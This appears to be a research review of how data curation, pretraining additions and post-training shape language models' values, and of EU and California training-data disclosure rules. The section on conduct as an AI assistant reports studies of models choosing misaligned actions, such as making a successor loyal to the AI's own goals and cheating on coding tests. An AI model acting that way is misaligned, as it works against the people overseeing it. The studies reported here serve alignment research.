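The best evidence concerns adding a small amount of specially written text to pretraining and selecting the example answers for post-training. There is less evidence about crawling, quality filters and deduplication, because researchers have mostly counted the text these steps remove rather than trained models to measure the effect of removing it. A count of removed text is weaker evidence than an ablation, which compares models whose training data differ in one known way. Correlations fall in between, because they can show that a corpus and a model have similar leanings but not that the corpus caused the model's.

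### Political stances

English pretraining corpora appear to contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, excluding collections of code and mathematics. They had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

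| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, main pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, mid-training) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3's example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3's preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data contains less political text than the pretraining data, but that text leans further left. The labels follow American usage. The prompt gave "death tax" as an example of right-leaning language and "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning.

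To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues used a separate classifier to find documents for and against eight policies, such as a larger welfare state and stricter limits on migration. They scored each dataset on each policy:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

A dataset with 300 documents for a larger welfare state and 100 against it would score 0.5. The researchers then asked the models about 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries, including one on free childcare. They presented each statement in 72 combinations of wording and instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each.

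Across the eight policies, the stances in the data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step. The correlation was 0.92 between Dolma 3 and the Olmo 3 base model, and 0.96 between Olmo 3's example answers and the model trained on them. Pythia's correlation was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the number of invalid answers the model gave.

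Eight policies are very few data points. For Falcon2, whose correlation was also 0.88, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The result also can't show that a model learned its stances from its own corpus rather than from something all the corpora share, because the four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 correlate that closely, Falcon2's stances must have a correlation of at least 0.71 with Dolma 3, which Falcon2 wasn't trained on.

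Ceron and colleagues infer from the similarity between datasets that curation may have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall politics, but correlation doesn't measure how strong the stances are. A corpus that scores 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1 on three policies correlates perfectly with one that scores 0.4, 0.8 and −0.2, although the second is twice as one-sided. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is 44% higher in the Pile than in Dolma 3, a gap too large to be sampling error. Ceron and colleagues also found that the Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly from both Olmo 3 datasets on foreign policy and economic policy. They conclude that curation preserves the direction of a stance but can change its strength.

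Even that conclusion is hard to test with these datasets, because people had selected or filtered all of them, leaving no unfiltered corpus for comparison. If developers all remove similar kinds of text, their corpora will look alike even if the removal changed each one substantially. The Pile also differs from Dolma 3 in sources and age, so filtering may not explain the 44% gap.

The classifier probably understates the leftward lean. In a test on news articles, it identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Correcting for this difference alone would raise Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to about 2.25. In a second test, on documents from the training data, the rates were closer (89% and 81%), and the corrected ratio would be about 1.9. The comparison between datasets still holds if the classifier makes the same errors on each one, but it could be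 misleading if, for example, the Pile's left-leaning documents are easier to recognise.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted articles from news outlets with a known political leaning and again found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in the three datasets that record web addresses. This is only modest support, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list were classified as left-leaning.

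The study therefore gives good evidence that these corpora lean left and weaker evidence that they cause the models to lean left. Waight and colleagues provide some causal evidence, since further training on scripted Chinese news made a model's answers more favourable to the government. But they added text to an existing model, which doesn't show how much a quality filter affects political stances. To measure that, researchers would have to train one version of a model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then ask both the same political questions.

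### Conduct as an AI assistant

The web contains a lot of writing about AI, some of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. A model playing the part of an AI assistant might learn from that writing how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

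The researchers told each base model that it was an AI assistant and presented it with 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own goals. The second action is misaligned, meaning that the AI pursues its own ends against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

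Tice and colleagues trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they used a word list to remove text about AI, which was 9.3% of the main pretraining data. The other two had the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced situations like those in the test questions and behaved badly (for one version) or well (for the other). These documents covered about two-thirds of the test questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for each question covered.

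| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding well-chosen text amounting to 1% of the data thus had a much larger effect than filtering out 9% of the data. The result for the questions without matching documents shows that the model hadn't simply memorised the answers. But those questions were still close in subject to the added text, because a language model wrote both sets of questions from writing about AI safety.

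The content of the added text mattered a lot. Tice and colleagues also tried adding about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories were far less effective than documents about the high-stakes situations in the test, possibly because most of a novel is about things other than the AI's behavior.

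The evidence that stories about bad AIs make models worse is mixed. Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, but the word list used to filter that text also removed favourable and neutral discussion. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others.

Tice and colleagues found that developers could add the synthetic text late in training. In base models, adding it only near the end changed behaviour more than adding it throughout. After post-training, a model trained on the text from the start made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on it only in an extra stage at the very end. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

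In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for starting early. They had a language model, guided by a written set of principles, write first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Half of the chosen text was harmful. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training data. The researchers trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only at the end, then gave both models identical post-training.

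The model that saw the reflections throughout training followed the principles more closely and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas models without early reflections favoured learning and creativity. The model that saw the reflections only at the end did not improve on the dilemmas in this way. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones in helping the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

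Minder and colleagues also trained a model without the harmful documents (5.5% of the tokens), and it showed no comparable improvement on the dilemmas. This is one of the few direct comparisons of filtering out harmful text with adding text, and adding text had the larger effect on behavior.

The two studies disagree about timing, possibly because their tests differed. Tice and colleagues' documents closely resembled their test questions, so seeing them late in training may have been enough for the model to learn the expected answers. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas required the model to apply general principles to unfamiliar cases. On these dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 in the larger one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The benefits also shrank when the post-training answers didn't match the voice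 of the reflections.

### Whose language and knowledge a model represents

A model that never sees Gujarati can't learn it, so no experiment is needed to show that removing a language entirely affects what a model represents. The effect is less certain when a filter reduces a group's share of the text without eliminating it. Most of the evidence on these cases consists of counts or scores. Studies of school newspapers, personal websites and dialects show whose writing a filter is more likely to reject, but they didn't involve training models on the remaining text.

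Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on data selected by the FineWeb-Edu filter were worse at predicting tweets, especially tweets labelled African American. Because this was an ablation, the filter is very likely the cause. But software assigned the labels, and a model that is worse at predicting someone's tweets may not be worse at answering that person's questions.

The evidence is stronger for effects on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' biosecurity filter left a gap in the model's knowledge that persisted after retraining, and Fan and colleagues saw a milder loss when they left out medical publishers. Both teams removed a subject deliberately, whereas a quality filter usually only reduces the amount of text on a subject or by a group. How much a model loses from that reduction probably depends on how much text is left, and removing the same number of pages matters more for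 a language with 100,000 pages in a crawl than for English.

Judging by how much text each step removes, language identification and quality filtering should affect representation more than harm filters do.

### What survives post-training?

People mostly use finished assistants, so an effect on a base model matters less if post-training erases it. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, on about 4 billion tokens of example answers followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After this, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

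The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was the worst of the four before post-training, but it too ended up better than the ordinary one. Li, Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with 4chan posts. Their explanation, that a model can more easily avoid what it has learned to recognise, may apply here too.

Pretraining effects may also have survived post-training unusually easily in this experiment. The safety examples used in post-training dealt mostly with users seeking harmful help, while the test was about AIs deceiving people or seeking power. Post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have narrowed the gap between 34% and 9%.

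OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less favourable result with the same documents. OpenAI trained three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini: one with 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, one with 340 million tokens about badly behaved AIs, and one with neither. All three were then trained on example answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for correct solutions, mainly to problems in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences.

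The pattern did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversations, the versions trained on either set of documents generally behaved at least as well as the version trained on neither, and the choice of set usually made little difference. In tasks where the model acted on its own, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three versions were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may simply make the subject of misbehaviour more prominent to the model.

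This experiment shows that a large effect on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to an assistant's behavior. It doesn't refute the case for starting early, because OpenAI added the documents after ordinary pretraining.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing earlier and later training directly. In an invented world, a model acts as a dispatcher who assigns crews to trading ships and can either follow a charter meant to be fair to the crews or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

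The researchers repeated the experiment after changing 2% of the examples, 164 in all, to favour the cheaper crew where the two motives conflicted. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it could still recite it and said it preferred following rules to making profits. Across three models and a wide range of doses, changing the decisions in the examples affected behaviour more than changing the amount of earlier text.

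The earlier text mattered more where the later examples gave no guidance. In one version of the experiment, Baines and colleagues used example decisions that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on text about the charter beforehand raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they were trained on first.

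These experiments used mid-training, and the trading world was fictional, so the models had no earlier tendencies to override. A value that appears in millions of ordinary web pages might be harder to change with 164 examples.

Example answers also have a large effect on political stances. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked four base models during training on one of two popular collections of example answers. At intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including immigration and abortion, and had another model judge whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca,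 a synthetic collection, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 percentage points.

Neither dataset's makers set out to teach views on immigration. WildChat's political answers are mostly neutral, probably because the chatbot that wrote them tended to avoid taking sides. Developers who train on such answers can therefore pass on the results of another company's decisions without meaning to.

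After this stage, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, and report that stances seldom moved much. But some shifts were large. One method raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. They attribute the usual stability to standard datasets, in which the better and worse answers tend to differ in style but take the same side. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, one method raised support on immigration by 53 points, while another still had almost no effect.

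In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions where the majority answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained models on example answers in proportions ranging from all one group's to all the other's. The models gave the answers of the group with more examples even more often than those answers appeared in the training data. This lean also appeared, less strongly, on questions that the training hadn't covered.

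A second round of training on example answers could bring any of the models back to an even balance if the new examples were roughly balanced. Training on preferences between answers preserved more of the original lean, and a model with a strong lean needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. After some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of answers restored balance. Liu and colleagues created these leans during post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how easily developers could remove a lean that came from pretraining.

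Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in commercial models. They took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, trained them on Google's example answers, and compared them with the released versions. The two sets behaved very similarly on tests of moral dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at programming, so the later stages of training apparently changed little, at least in Gemini. This comparison can't separate the effect of the example answers from that of pretraining.

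In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that filtering the fine-tuning data to remove examples of an undesirable trait often works surprisingly poorly. A trait may therefore come from somewhere other than the examples that plainly show it.

Pretraining can also influence the tools developers use in post-training. One such tool is the reward model, a language model adapted to score an assistant's answers so that training can favour the highest-scoring ones. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Meta's Llama favour agency (roughly, achievement and independence), while those built on Google's Gemma favour communion (care and belonging). These biases are already visible in the word probabilities of the pretrained models. Some apparent effects of post-training may therefore have begun in the pretraining of a different model, the one on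 which the reward model was built.

### Source pool, small additions or post-training?

What people write on the web may largely determine the direction of a model's political stances, with filters only adjusting them. Ceron and colleagues found that the pretraining corpora lean the same way, that the models mostly do too, and that Olmo 3's base model already has the pattern its finished versions show. But this evidence covers only eight policies, and human selection shaped all of the corpora. The experiments on conduct also count against the view that the source pool matters most, because 1% of added text greatly changed a model's choices while the rest of the pool stayed the same.

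The view that small, targeted additions matter most is based on those experiments. Their strength is that the researchers changed one thing and measured the result. But the largest effects appear on tests that resemble the added text, and OpenAI found almost no effect in realistic tasks. Minder and colleagues' results are more encouraging because their dilemmas were unfamiliar to the models, but the models were small and those tests were also multiple choice.

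Bhatia and colleagues, Baines and colleagues and the Gemini comparison provide evidence that post-training strongly shapes a model's values. A few hundred or a few thousand examples can override much larger amounts of earlier text, at least on the behaviour the examples demonstrate. The results also depend on who chooses the examples. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that post-training moved early Llama models in a direction quite different from a human reference group's values, but moved Qwen models almost directly towards them. Most of these studies held pretraining fixed, so they don't show that its influence is weak. Ziems and colleagues argue that developers should attend to human values at every stage and not only in "a cursory post-training stage".

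| Choice | Effect on values | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source pool | Corpora lean left, and models' stances follow a similar pattern | Moderate for the lean, weak for its effect on models: a correlation over eight policies |
| Language identification | Determines which languages a model can learn | Strong for languages removed entirely; mostly counts for mixed pages and dialects |
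| Quality filters | Reduce informal writing and some groups' text; one filter made tweets harder to predict | Many counts and one ablation for representation; no ablation for stances |
| Deduplication | No consistent change in gender bias | Weak: one pair of models at each size |
| Harm filters | Remove some writing by and about minorities; toxic text can make a model easier to correct | Counts for the first effect, small ablations for the second |
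| Removing a technical subject | Leaves a lasting gap in knowledge | Strong: ablations, including retraining |
| Mixture weights | Change what a model is good at; effect on stances unknown | Strong for skills, almost none for stances |
| Removing text about AI | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% | Moderate: one ablation, before post-training |
| Adding text about well-behaved AIs | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 34% to 9% after post-training | Strong on similar questions, weak in realistic tasks |
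| Example answers in post-training | Quickly change stances and can override mid-training | Strong: several ablations, with models of up to about 110 billion parameters |
| Preference training | Usually a smaller change, unless the answers clearly disagree | Moderate: ablations whose results vary by method |

Which choice matters most therefore depends on the kind of value. Example answers probably have the most influence on a model's stances and conduct on the subjects they cover. Pretraining has more influence on subjects they leave out, and developers can't write examples for everything an assistant might face. For language and knowledge, the early choices probably matter most, because post-training uses so much less text. Tice and colleagues' post-training used less than 1% as many tokens as their pretraining. That is enough to change how a model answers a question about immigration,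 but very little for learning a language.

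## What must developers disclose, and does it reveal their judgments?

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 now require developers to publish a description of their training data. So far the descriptions mostly name broad kinds of source. They reveal very little about filters, deduplication or mixture weights, partly because developers answer vaguely and partly because the EU deliberately left most of those choices off its disclosure form.

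### From datasheets to a single sentence

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues had already proposed a more probing form. They asked dataset creators to explain how they had cleaned the data, including any items they removed, and to state whether they had kept the raw version and would share the cleaning software. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists other questions from the form, about who collected the data and, if it is a sample of a larger set, how they chose it.

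Answering the questions in full would expose much of a pretraining pipeline, including the crawl, the filters and their thresholds. Outsiders who also had the raw pages could see what each filter removed, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4's word list. But the questions on cleaning cover how the creators cleaned the data, not why they cleaned it that way, and developers don't have to answer them.

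Meanwhile, the reports on leading models have become less informative. OpenAI published GPT-3's mixture weights, but it described GPT-5's training data in one sentence, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes in full. That sentence lists the public internet, business partners, and OpenAI's users, trainers and researchers as sources. Mistral's documentation for Mistral Large 3 refers to data "curated from a variety of sources to ensure broad coverage and high-quality learning", but doesn't explain how it was curated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the system card for a later model, mentions "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality" but doesn't define quality. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that some reports don't mention harm filters at all.

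Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes developers' secrecy about training data to competition. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, adds that copyright lawsuits give them another reason for secrecy. Orr also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Its December 2025 edition found training data among the most opaque subjects, particularly how developers acquire it and what its characteristics are.

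### What the EU form covers

The AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including those that give their models away, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" (Article 53(1)(d)). Companies must use an official form. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and should be comprehensive "instead of technically detailed".

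The form is part of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A company has to give:

- the amount of text, in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion
- the name of every large public dataset it used
- for pages it crawled itself, the crawler's name, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (small companies can list fewer)
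- whether it used licensed data, other private data, its users' data or synthetic data
- how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content

The upper limit of the middle band for text is 10,000 times its lower limit. The highest band has no upper limit, so developers tick the same box for a model trained on 12 trillion tokens as for one trained on 50 trillion.

The EU rule for naming datasets also lets a developer leave out the source it favoured most. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type after filtering. That share depends on how much text the dataset holds, not on how often the model trains on it. English Wikipedia was under 1% of GPT-3's distinct tokens, but the model trained on it more times than on any other source, so OpenAI could have left it unnamed under this rule.

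The Commission's form has required fields for only two kinds of processing, copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, and the Commission specifies that the illegal-content field excludes "data selection practices". Using a quality classifier to drop nine-tenths of the web is a selection practice, so a company need not describe it in that field. The Commission also exempts "the exact mix and composition of data sources" from disclosure and intends to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as confidential business information.

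Only one requirement could reveal a little about developers' judgments. A company that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate its "general approach to selecting those parts". Read literally, this covers almost everyone who filters Common Crawl, though a company could probably satisfy it with a sentence.

These exemptions fit badly with some of the Commission's own aims. It hopes the summaries will let businesses judge how diverse a model's data is and let researchers evaluate the model's limitations. Both groups would need to know roughly how much of the data is in each language or from each kind of source. *Fallacies of Data Transparency* calls this kind of mismatch between a transparency rule's goals and the information needed to meet them a "disclosure gap".

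The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has had the power to act since 2 August 2026. It can order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office can check whether a company has completed the form properly, but it won't check whether a particular work is in the data.

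The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of the developers it contacted had not published a summary.

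### OpenAI's summary, step by step

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and follows the form closely. The table compares it with the steps of a typical pipeline.

| Step | What OpenAI discloses | What a reader can't reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Common Crawl; its own crawler, GPTBot; dates; kinds of website | Which crawls and sites it used, and how GPTBot ranks pages |
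| Text extraction | Nothing about web pages | Which parts of a page count as text |
| Language | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of EU languages | Any language's share, or what happens to mixed pages |
| Quality filtering | That OpenAI does it | The examples of good text, and the threshold |
| Deduplication | That OpenAI does it | What counts as a copy, and how many copies stay |
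| Harm filtering | Keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers, all of which it "may" use | The word lists, the labelled examples and the policy |
| Mixture | More than 10 trillion tokens of text | Any source's share, and the tests that decided it |
| Synthetic text | Three of the models that wrote it | How much they wrote, and from what instructions |

In the field for domains, OpenAI gives only categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". In its entry for Common Crawl, the only public dataset it names, it doesn't say which parts it selected either.

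OpenAI excludes some websites for piracy, using the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets "as a signal". Anyone can look up that list, but a site's presence on it doesn't prove that OpenAI excluded the site.

OpenAI also takes steps to apply a site's robots.txt rules for GPTBot to public datasets, where those rules are available. A publisher that blocks GPTBot might also keep OpenAI from training on copies of its pages in Common Crawl. This part of the summary is useful to publishers because they couldn't have learned this from their own server logs.

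Other answers seem to be standard text. OpenAI's description of the private data it obtained from third parties, "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", also appears in its *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*. Only the model's name differs. The data may have been similar for all three models, but the wording is too general for a reader to tell.

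### How other companies fill in the form

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin and at Mozilla have developed a way to grade the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 checks that produce two grades. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find it, understand it and act on it.

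In January 2026, the AI Accountability Lab could find only five training-data summaries. Its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, and it lists another 46 models that the lab thinks should have one. The lab gave its best grades mostly to smaller developers that favour openness. Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, compared with C+ and D+ for GPT-6 Astra and C and D+ for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above C+ on either measure.

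The checks follow the official form, so a company could get a high grade without revealing its mixture weights. Low grades are more informative, because they show that a company hasn't supplied what the form requires. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives examples from August. Most companies said they used Common Crawl but not which of its crawls, so nobody could look up the pages. No company had listed the websites it crawled. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

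The form is partly to blame. Soon after its release, Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether companies should work out the top 10% of domains separately for each type of data, such as text or images, or for all types together. This ambiguity hardly excuses a company for listing no domains, though it might excuse listing the wrong ones.

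Even complete answers would be self-reported. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, notes that no outside audit confirms them, and that most of the questions cover whether a company used a kind of source, not how much of it. A company that trained almost entirely on licensed text ticks the same box as one that licensed a single collection.

### California's question about reasons

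AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of any generative AI system offered to Californians to post documentation about the system's training data on their websites, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The law applies to systems released since 2022 and exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics that California requires developers to cover. Several resemble the EU's, such as the sources of the data, when the developer collected it and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must also explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and whether and why they cleaned or processed the data. The EU form does not require reasons for filtering.

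The disclosures so far contain little detail. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, compares those from OpenAI and Anthropic and finds Anthropic's more structured, with an explanation for each required item. Both companies described general categories, such as public information, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data, without naming any dataset. The firm infers that they applied the words "high-level summary" to every item to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the size of the datasets in the "trillions of tokens".

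Developers asked to state the purpose of their datasets can also respond with a slogan. In its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), Inflection AI says that its datasets further its mission to create AI that will "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". The statement does not explain how this mission affected which pages the company kept.

The two laws at least let people compare a company's answers. In its EU summary, OpenAI says its crawled data goes back to about March 2013. In its California disclosure, according to Popular AI, it says it began collecting data around 2018. Both statements could be true if the older pages came from someone else's archive, but the EU form has a separate section for public archives such as Common Crawl, so it is unclear whether that explains the difference.

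### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. Part of its case is about trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that datasets and the way it uses them are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Forcing xAI to publish such secrets would, it argues, be an unconstitutional taking of its property. A later motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, describes the law as handing competitors "a roadmap".

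California answers that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI responds that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

The other part of the case is about compelled speech. LawAI explains in a commentary that a law requiring a company to publish information about its product regulates the company's speech, and that the outcome can depend on how demanding a test the court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. xAI also argues that the law is too vague.

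California wants an easier test, arguing that the summaries state facts about a product and help people compare AI systems and see where biases might come from. In a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta calls this "classic commercial speech". In a supporting brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute adds that people need the information as citizens as well as consumers, because a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems.

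On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continued. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so xAI still had to comply.

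The trade-secret argument is hard to believe when applied to the kind of statement companies have published. xAI's own statement names only broad groups of data. The argument would be much stronger against a requirement to disclose filters and mixture weights.

Open Future suspects that all the major developers pretrain on more or less the same public text. If so, complete lists of sources would look nearly identical and reveal no secrets, and companies would differ mainly in how they select and weight that text. Companies have the most reason to hide these choices, which are also the ones outsiders would most need to see in order to dispute them.

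### Should developers disclose contents or reasons?

Orr argues that even a much more detailed list of a dataset's contents wouldn't make developers accountable, because it wouldn't explain why they included something or how anyone could contest the decision. Orr also warns that documentation written afterwards tends to turn improvised decisions into a tidy story, which hides that someone could have decided differently.

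For example, the Marin team switched the main web dataset for its 8-billion-parameter model partly because more computing time had become available. A reader who saw both datasets on a list might assume that the team had found the second to be better.

The reply to Orr is that many people need to know what the training data contains. A newspaper that wants to license its archive or sue over it has to know whether a company used its articles, whatever the company's motives were. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the summaries on these grounds, citing the crawlers' names, the dates and the description of what the crawlers collected. Contents are also easier to verify. A publisher can compare a list of crawled domains with its own server logs, but it can't check a company's statement that it filtered the web "for quality".

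Rights holders don't have such lists yet. The Commission only recommends that, when a rights holder asks, companies say whether they trained on a domain missing from the published list. OpenAI has opposed a stronger duty in California. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that the company's representative told legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data.

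The reply is convincing for copyright, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a model handles a dialect badly. A forum might appear on the list of domains even if a quality filter had removed most of its posts, and the list wouldn't show whether the model trained on the remaining posts once or seven times.

A developer can let others check its reasons by publishing the material it used to make a decision, such as the prompt for a classifier, the reference corpus, the threshold and the test results. Penedo and colleagues did much of this for FineWeb-Edu, so someone who thinks its school-based standard undervalues ordinary conversation can find the responsible sentence in the prompt, change it and test the result. Neither the EU nor California clearly requires a developer to publish any of this material.

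## How can outsiders check and challenge the choices?

To challenge a data choice, an outsider has to see what the corpus contains, test what effect the choice had, and find someone with the power to change it. Open projects have made it fairly easy to inspect the corpus and test the choices, but few developers, open or closed, give outsiders a way to get a decision changed.

### Searching an open corpus

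Ordinary software can't search trillions of tokens, so researchers have built special tools. One is WIMBD (*What's In My Big Data?*), which Elazar and colleagues released in 2023. It counts things such as web domains and repeated documents by splitting the corpus among many processors and adding up the results, and it looks up phrases through an index like a search engine's. The team used it to find that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model, were duplicates.

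Infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues released in 2024, counts phrases of any length. It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For the corpus "the cat saw the dog", the sorted list is:

1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

Both occurrences of "the" end up next to each other, as do all occurrences of any other phrase. To count a phrase, the software only has to find the start and end of its block, which it does by repeatedly halving the list. For a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, 43 halvings are enough to find either end. The index takes about seven bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for that corpus.

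The same index can be used to predict the next token in a text. The software finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus, then picks the token that most often follows it. On text written by people, the prediction was correct 47% of the time.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses the index to connect a model's answer with its training data. It finds the stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the corpus, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and ranks the documents containing them by their similarity to the conversation. In one demonstration, the model's Tolkien-style story included the line "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in fan fiction based on *The Hobbit*.

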